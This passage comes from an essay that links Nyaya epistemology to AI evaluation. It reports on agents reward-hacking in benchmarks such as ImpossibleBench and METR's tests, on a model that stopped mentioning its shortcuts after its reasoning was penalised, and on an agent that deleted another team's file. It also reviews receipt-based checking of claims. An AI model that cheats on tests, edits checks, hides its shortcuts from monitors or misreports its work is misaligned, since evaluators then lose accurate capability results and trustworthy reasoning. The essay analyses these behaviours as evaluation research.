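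As a smaller example, suppose an agent completes four of ten tasks properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the score is four out of six, or 67%. The 40% is right only if the agent couldn't have done any of the tasks it cheated on properly, and the 80% only if it could have done all of them. The 67% is right only if it would have done about as well on them as on the other six. The cheating provides little evidence for any of these assumptions. If the evaluator has missed some cheating, even the 40% may be too high.

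METR's standard rule makes sense for claims about ability because it avoids crediting the model with something it hasn't shown. But marking a task as failed can also suggest that the model couldn't do it. Taking a shortcut doesn't prove that, just as exposing a pseudo-reason for fire on the hill doesn't prove that there is no fire. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, based on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

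The standard rule also gives no credit on an item when the model obtained a true answer by cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If the model has cognitions, Gangesa could call that answer prama. METR had no reason to credit the answer, because METR wanted to know how long a task the model could complete within the rules.

### Tests that contradict the task

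It is often hard to tell whether an agent has cheated. In some of METR's runs, o3 tried to read stored answers that did not exist. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking but acknowledged that the label was doubtful when there were no answers to read.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids much of this difficulty by making the tests contradict the written task. It modifies two existing programming benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. The "one-off" versions change one expected answer, and the "conflicting" versions add a test that disagrees with an existing one. For example, one program has to count the whole numbers from 10 to 20 that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. There are two, 12 and 18, but the altered test expects three.

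Agents had instructions to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that followed these instructions perfectly would therefore score zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are smaller and usually involve a single file.

Most ways of passing require a program that gives a wrong result somewhere. But an agent can also pass by editing the faulty test, which is mainly what the Claude models did on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Although such an agent has disobeyed an instruction, its program may be correct. The benchmark therefore measures willingness to break the rules better than it measures how often agents pass with a program that doesn't work.

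The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% of the time with the strictest. A plain request to behave may have much less effect. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 reward-hacked in 80% of runs on one task. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the rate was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR ran each prompt 20 times, so the difference is three runs and could easily be chance, but the request did not lower the observed rate.

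Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let agents stop and ask for human help. This reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Like the option to abstain on a multiple-choice test, it gives the agent an alternative to submitting an answer it has reason to doubt.

Newer models differ widely in how often they reward-hack. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports December results from the AI safety company Gray Swan, which tested agents in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra reward-hacked 0.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. A check of the free space would have correctly passed, but it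 would not have covered everything that the person who set the task cared about.

### Success in acting as a test of truth

In Nyaya, the main test of a cognition's truth is whether acting on it succeeds, as when someone who seems to see water drinks it and is no longer thirsty. Vatsyayana begins his commentary on the *Nyaya-sutra* with this idea. Acting on a false cognition would fail, as when a traveller walks towards a mirage and stays thirsty.

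This test shows that a cognition is true, but not that its source was good. The person who mistook mist for smoke could climb the hill and warm their hands at the fire. That would confirm that there was a fire, but their reasoning would still be bad.

Mimamsa philosophers objected that the test leads to a regress. If the cognition of water needs support from the cognition that one's thirst has gone, the second cognition needs support too, and so on. They held that a cognition is authoritative in itself until something overturns it. Nyaya philosophers replied that people need a further check only when they have a doubt, and that someone who has just had a drink doesn't normally doubt it. This answer is reasonable in everyday life, but a thirsty sleeper can dream of drinking and feel satisfied.

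Developers use tests as a substitute for successful action. The developer runs the tank program on three cases because trying it on every tank would take too long. If the agent has fitted the program to those three cases, passing them no longer shows that the program works. Passing has become a deviating reason, since it occurs without the correctness it was meant to prove. The developer has to try the program on a case the agent didn't prepare for, such as the 300-litre tank, because running the same tests again will not help.

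Evaluators can plan for this by keeping some tests hidden. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, because an agent can't easily fit a program to a test it can't see. It also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, where agents normally use failed tests to find their mistakes. When agents could read the tests but not change them, their scores on the original tasks recovered, but they could still write programs that treated the tested cases specially.

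Hidden tests may add little when a language model already reviews the agent's work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking: tests hidden from the agent, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests brought only a minimal improvement. But the problems came from LiveCodeBench, where cheating seems easier to spot. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Evaluators should therefore probably keep hidden tests when checking large programs.

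Some results can't be tested quickly by acting on them. If an agent reports that a new safety method will prevent accidents, it could be years before anyone finds out whether it does. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that cheating is especially dangerous where success is hard to verify, and gives AI safety research as an example.

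Nyaya philosophers had a similar problem with scripture, because nobody can check in this life whether a ritual leads to heaven. The *Nyaya-sutra* cites medical teachings and spells, whose effects people can observe. It argues that because these work, their author is trustworthy, and people can rely on the same kind of author about things they can't observe.

Evaluators reason in much the same way when they check part of an agent's work thoroughly and trust the rest. This assumes the agent behaves the same way in both parts, which is doubtful if it can tell which part they will check. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. Choosing a random sample after the agent has finished partly avoids this problem, because the agent can't know in advance which pieces will be checked. Somebody must still be able to recognise bad work in the sample.

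### Looking for the cause in written reasoning

When an evaluator can't test a result by using it, the other Nyaya method is to ask whether the result came from a good source. For an agent, this means finding out what caused the answer. Evaluators can see the agent's actions and often some reasoning the model writes before acting or answering.

This reasoning has sometimes been quite informative. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR supplied a classifier to search the reasoning behind 2,752 of its earlier queries to o3. METR's staff read the highest-scoring cases and found that o3 discussed the hacks in its reasoning in much the same terms as in its visible output. They also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

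AISI had less success with later models in its cybersecurity tests. Every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't discuss the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it varies how much it writes from one action to the next. Other models discussed whether an action would be cheating and then took it. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

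Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of the model's shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that solution features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common during the run. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 112 to about 459, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. An evaluator who counted suspicious words would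 have seen a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run, although both runs were small and neither trained a model that Google released.

METR warned in 2025 that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggested using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring and then fixing them. That removes the shortcut without giving the model a reason to stop writing about it.

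A model that writes "I will store the three expected answers" gives the evaluator good reason to look for stored answers. If it writes nothing like this, the evaluator can't infer that it worked honestly. Models can also cheat without mentioning it, so silence is a deviating reason, and silent cheating became more common during Google's run. Evaluators can get better evidence by changing the situation. If an agent solves a task only when it can access a certain folder, the folder probably matters to how it solves the task, even if its written reasoning doesn't mention it. Gangesa used the same kind of evidence to identify the virtue behind each kind of prama.

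### Inference for oneself and proof for others

Nyaya authors distinguish inference for oneself from inference for others. A person who privately infers fire from smoke has made an inference for oneself, which takes place in the mind and needs no words. To convince a companion, the person then states a proof in five parts:

1. There is fire on the hill.
2. This is because there is smoke on it.
3. Wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen.
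4. This hill has smoke of that kind.
5. Therefore there is fire on the hill.

The proof works by leading the companion to form the combining judgement and so infer the fire. Annambhatta's textbook describes a speaker who has already made the same inference privately, but the proof can succeed even if the speaker hasn't. Someone who has climbed the hill and seen the flames might still point to the smoke when talking to a companion at the bottom who can't see them. The companion learns that there is fire, but not how the speaker knew.

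A model's written reasoning can serve as a proof in this sense. If a model gives the time for the 300-litre tank and writes "300 ÷ 20 = 15", a reader who can divide has good reason to believe the answer without trusting the model, even if the model copied it. But an evaluator may also treat that line as a report of how the model reached the answer, and the report can be false even when the arithmetic is correct.

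For the program that stores three answers, the written proof fails in both uses. Suppose the agent writes that the program works for every tank because it divides the volume by the rate. The reader can open the program and see that it doesn't divide, so they can reject the proof without knowing anything about the agent's reasoning. In Nyaya terms, the reason is unproved because the site, here the program, doesn't have it.

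The reasoning a model writes before answering resembles inference for oneself more than an explanation written afterwards does, but only roughly. In Nyaya, the private inference itself causes the conclusion, while a model's written steps may be only part of the cause. Google's accidental penalty also made the reasoning more like a statement for others, because the model's reward depended partly on how the reasoning looked to a judge.

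The *Nyaya-sutra* separates discussion, in which both sides want to find out what is true, from disputation, in which a debater wants to win and may use tricks such as deliberately misreading the opponent's words. It catalogues these tricks so that an honest debater can recognise them. An evaluator reading reasoning that a model learned to write under a penalty has some reason to treat it like a disputant's case, and to check each claim against the program or the record of actions before relying on it.

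## Two AI systems built on Nyaya categories

Two papers from 2026 use Nyaya categories to make AI systems easier to check. One trains a language model to write its reasoning under Nyaya headings, and the other labels an agent's claims by source and compares them with signed records of what the agent did.

### A puzzle in six parts

Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, fine-tuned small language models on logic puzzles solved in a fixed Nyaya format. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, learned from 55 examples.

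One of the test puzzles asks which of three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, owns the cat, which the dog and which the fish. The clues are that Bob has the cat, the dog isn't Alice's, and the fish isn't Carol's. The trained model's solution had six parts:

1. **Doubt.** The model wrote that it had to find out who has which pet, and chose one of five traditional kinds of doubt.
2. **Sources.** Under perception it copied the three clues. Under inference it worked out that, since Bob has the cat, Alice must have the fish and Carol the dog. Under comparison it called this a standard assignment problem. Under testimony it gave the principle that a person who can't have one item must have one of the others.
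3. **Five-part proof.** It restated the argument as a thesis, reason, rule, application and conclusion.
4. **Suppositional reasoning (*tarka*).** It supposed that Alice doesn't have the fish or Carol doesn't have the dog, and wrote that this would contradict the clues.
5. **Pseudo-reasons.** It listed five kinds and wrote "No" beside each.
6. **Ascertainment.** It gave the answer, which is right, with high confidence.

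Sathish presents this as a perfect example, but several parts contribute little to the reasoning. The model chose the kind of doubt that Sathish defines as contradictory testimony, although the paper uses a nearly identical puzzle to illustrate a different kind. The proof has a rule but lacks the concrete example the format requires, such as the kitchen in the proof about smoke. The fourth part claims a contradiction without deriving one. The five "No"s would look the same if the model hadn't checked anything.

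### Ten right answers, or four

Sathish reports that the 8-billion-parameter model answered all ten test puzzles correctly and followed the format on four. Its most common format error was leaving out the check for pseudo-reasons.

The figure of ten is doubtful. The paper's puzzle-by-puzzle results grade only the four outputs that followed the format and leave the other six blank. The published confidence interval, 51% to 100%, also fits four puzzles better than ten. With Wilson's formula, a common method, the lower end of a 95% interval is *n*/(*n* + 3.84) when all *n* answers are right, which gives 51% for four answers and 72% for ten. A breakdown by type of puzzle gives four right out of ten, apparently because it counts the blanks as wrong.

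The true number is probably in between. One sample output reached the right answer but stopped before the pseudo-reason check. Sathish marks another as "unknown" because it was cut short, though it had already reached the right answer.

Even a score of ten out of ten would be weak evidence that the model can solve such puzzles. Two of the ten also share identification numbers with puzzles among the 55 examples, so they may not have been entirely new to the model.

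Sathish compared the trained models with untrained versions, under a length limit that cut their outputs short. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 40% with or without the Nyaya training. A 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 20 examples, went from 0% to 20%, or two puzzles solved if this test also had ten.

So there is no good evidence that the format made the larger model better at these puzzles. A fairer test would use many more puzzles, leave room for complete answers, and include a model trained on the same examples with ordinary worked solutions. It would also account for the difference in solution length, since the Nyaya solutions averaged about 3,200 tokens (word fragments) and Sathish puts ordinary step-by-step solutions at about 300.

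### Right answers without the method

Sathish concludes that the model learned the substance of Nyaya reasoning even where it failed to follow the form. That is possible, but the 8-billion-parameter model had already been trained to reason and could solve some of the puzzles before it saw any Nyaya examples. When it gives a right answer without the prescribed steps, the answer may come from the new training, from what it could already do, or from luck.

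The format was supposed to help with this problem. Sathish writes that the *tarka* part distinguishes genuine reasoning from lucky guesses. It can't do that when an answer omits it, and even when an answer includes it, the format-checking program tests little more than whether the required sections and fields are present. Sathish also designed a check in which a language model would grade the content of each part, but didn't run it on the test answers.

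One output from the 3-billion-parameter model shows why the content matters. It restates the puzzle as four premises: P implies Q, Q implies R, Q is true, and P is false. It then infers P from Q, which runs the first rule backwards, like inferring smoke from fire. Next, it concludes that the first rule must be wrong because P is false, which doesn't follow either. Its five-part proof ends with the conclusion that A and B are both false, though the puzzle mentions neither.

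Even so, the proof's opening thesis, that P is false and that Q and R are true, was correct. That answer follows directly from the stated facts, so it may not depend on the mistakes, and even the early Nyaya authors might accept it. But nobody could learn the answer from that proof. Sathish describes the output as correct reasoning that stopped before the last two parts.

### Following a claim to its receipt

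In Sathish's format, the model itself generates a record of where each step came from. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system called NabaOS that relies less on the model's own output. Suppose a user asks an agent to look for messages from Alice, and the agent replies, "Alice sent you 3 emails."

The software around the model runs the search and writes a receipt that records which tool ran and when, how many results it returned, and facts such as the sender and subject lines. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge one. It then gives the model the search results and the receipt's number.

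The model labels each claim in its reply with a source. Here it labels the claim as direct tool output and cites the receipt. A checker looks up the receipt, verifies the signature, and confirms that the search returned three results. If the reply had said five emails, the checker would have flagged it.

The checker handles other labels differently. If the agent adds that Alice seems worried about the deadline, it should label this an inference, and the checker confirms only that the emails it is based on exist. For a claim that there were no results, the checker confirms that the search came back empty. For a claim from an outside source, it confirms that the agent fetched that source. It flags claims with no evidence as ungrounded. Models left out the labels in roughly 8% to 15% of replies, and the system treats the whole of any such reply as ungrounded.

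Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The agent's reply was correct in 600 of them, and Basu had inserted an error in the other 1,200. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct replies. The best alternative, a classifier based on features of the reply, caught 68% and wrongly flagged 10%.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
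|---|---|
| Citing a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Reporting no results when there were some | 91.3% |
| Misstating a fact from the results | 89.1% |
| Misstating the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as tool output | 82.3% |
| Citing a source the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

There were 200 errors of each kind, so the overall rate should be the average of these six rates, about 87%. The paper's rates for the four languages do average 91%, so the two sets of figures don't agree. The test also favors the system, because Basu inserted the kinds of error it was built to catch. Basu acknowledges that real errors may be subtler.

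### A sound receipt for a false claim

A receipt shows where a claim came from, but a pramana must also yield truth.

If Alice sent four emails but the mail program has not yet indexed the latest one, the search returns three, the receipt records three, and the agent reports three. The checker passes this false claim. In Basu's test, claims marked "Fully Verified" were right 98.7% of the time, and most of the exceptions were of this kind, with a valid receipt for wrong data. An early Nyaya author would say that the search only resembled a pramana. But the receipt looks just like one from a complete search, so the user can't tell from it whether the search was complete.

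If the agent never searches, makes up the figure of three, and happens to be right, the checker flags a true claim. Basu found that 71.2% of ungrounded claims were true, so a user who rejected them all would reject more true claims than false ones. The flag is still useful, because the agent would probably have said three even if Alice had sent none.

On Gangesa's view, a user who believes the made-up figure gains prama (true cognition), like the person who believes the parrot. A user who sees the flag has a reason to doubt the figure and may not form the belief at all. The flag therefore prevents some true cognitions along with the false ones.

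The check on inferences has a narrower gap. It can catch an unproved reason, as when the agent infers that Alice is worried from emails she never sent, but it can't catch a deviating one. If Alice did write three times about the deadline, the claim that she is worried passes, although people who aren't worried also write about deadlines. Basu says the system doesn't check whether the agent reasons well.

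Later systems keep more detailed records. The system in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) ties each claim to an exact passage of tool output, which should make a misleading paraphrase easier to spot. The software in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) provides no way to sign the model's own prose or tool content that the software classes as untrusted. This separates whether a tool returned some text from whether to believe it. But even an exact quotation can leave out relevant evidence if the search was incomplete.

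### What the papers keep and what they change

| Category | Nyaya | Sathish | Basu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Contact between a sense organ and an object | Facts stated in the puzzle | Direct tool output |
| Inference | Reasoning from something that the target pervades | Deductions from the clues | Conclusions from tool output |
| Comparison | Learning what a word refers to through a likeness | Recognising a familiar type of puzzle | Analogies and comparisons |
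| Testimony | The statement of a trustworthy speaker | Laws of logic and other general principles | Outside sources |
| Absence | Not a separate source | Not used | Empty results |

Both papers use "perception" more broadly than Nyaya does. A model that reads "Bob has the cat" has no contact with Bob or the cat, so a Nyaya author would more naturally call this testimony. The same could apply to an agent that reads a search tool's report about a mailbox.

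Sathish keeps most of the five-part proof, including the general rule with an example, and, like the *Nyaya-sutra*, starts from doubt and ends in a conclusion. But the format requires all four sources in every solution, while Nyaya authors think one can be enough: someone who sees a pot doesn't also need an analogy. The format also makes *tarka* compulsory, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a way to settle matters when two rival claims both seem to have a source behind them.

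Sathish makes a more serious change to the definition of a deviating reason. In Nyaya, a reason is deviating if it sometimes occurs without the target. Sathish defines it as a reason that correlates with the conclusion but doesn't cause it. Smoke doesn't cause fire, so by this definition inferring fire from smoke, the standard example of a good inference, would be fallacious.

Basu calls the system "an engineering adaptation, not a philosophical interpretation", which is fair. It is faithful to Nyaya in one important way, because Nyaya authors also check a doubtful cognition by asking what source it came from. But its treatment of absence comes from the rival Mimamsa school. Basu describes all six of the system's categories as Nyaya ones, while also crediting Kumarila, a Mimamsa author, with the idea that absence has a source of its own.

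According to the encyclopedia, the early Nyaya texts say that people know absences by inference, while Uddyotakara and later authors say that people sometimes perceive them, as when someone looks at a table and sees that their glasses aren't there. Kellner (2005), in *Negation in Indian Philosophy*, explains that Kumarila objected that the senses can't be in contact with something absent. He proposed a separate source of knowledge, the failure of all the other sources to reveal the thing.

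Vatsyayana's account of how people come to know an absence may be more useful to Basu than Kumarila's extra source of knowledge. As Kellner reports it, a person reasons that if the thing were here, they would cognise it just as they cognise the things around it, and since they don't, it isn't here. If the table is cluttered enough to hide the glasses, they may be there even though the person doesn't see them.

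The same condition should apply to an empty search result. If the agent searches only the inbox and Alice's emails are in the archive, the search finds nothing, the receipt correctly records zero results, and the checker passes the false claim that Alice hasn't written. To support that claim, the system would also need evidence that the search would have found an email from Alice if there had been one. It could get some of this evidence by searching the same way for an email it knows is in the archive.
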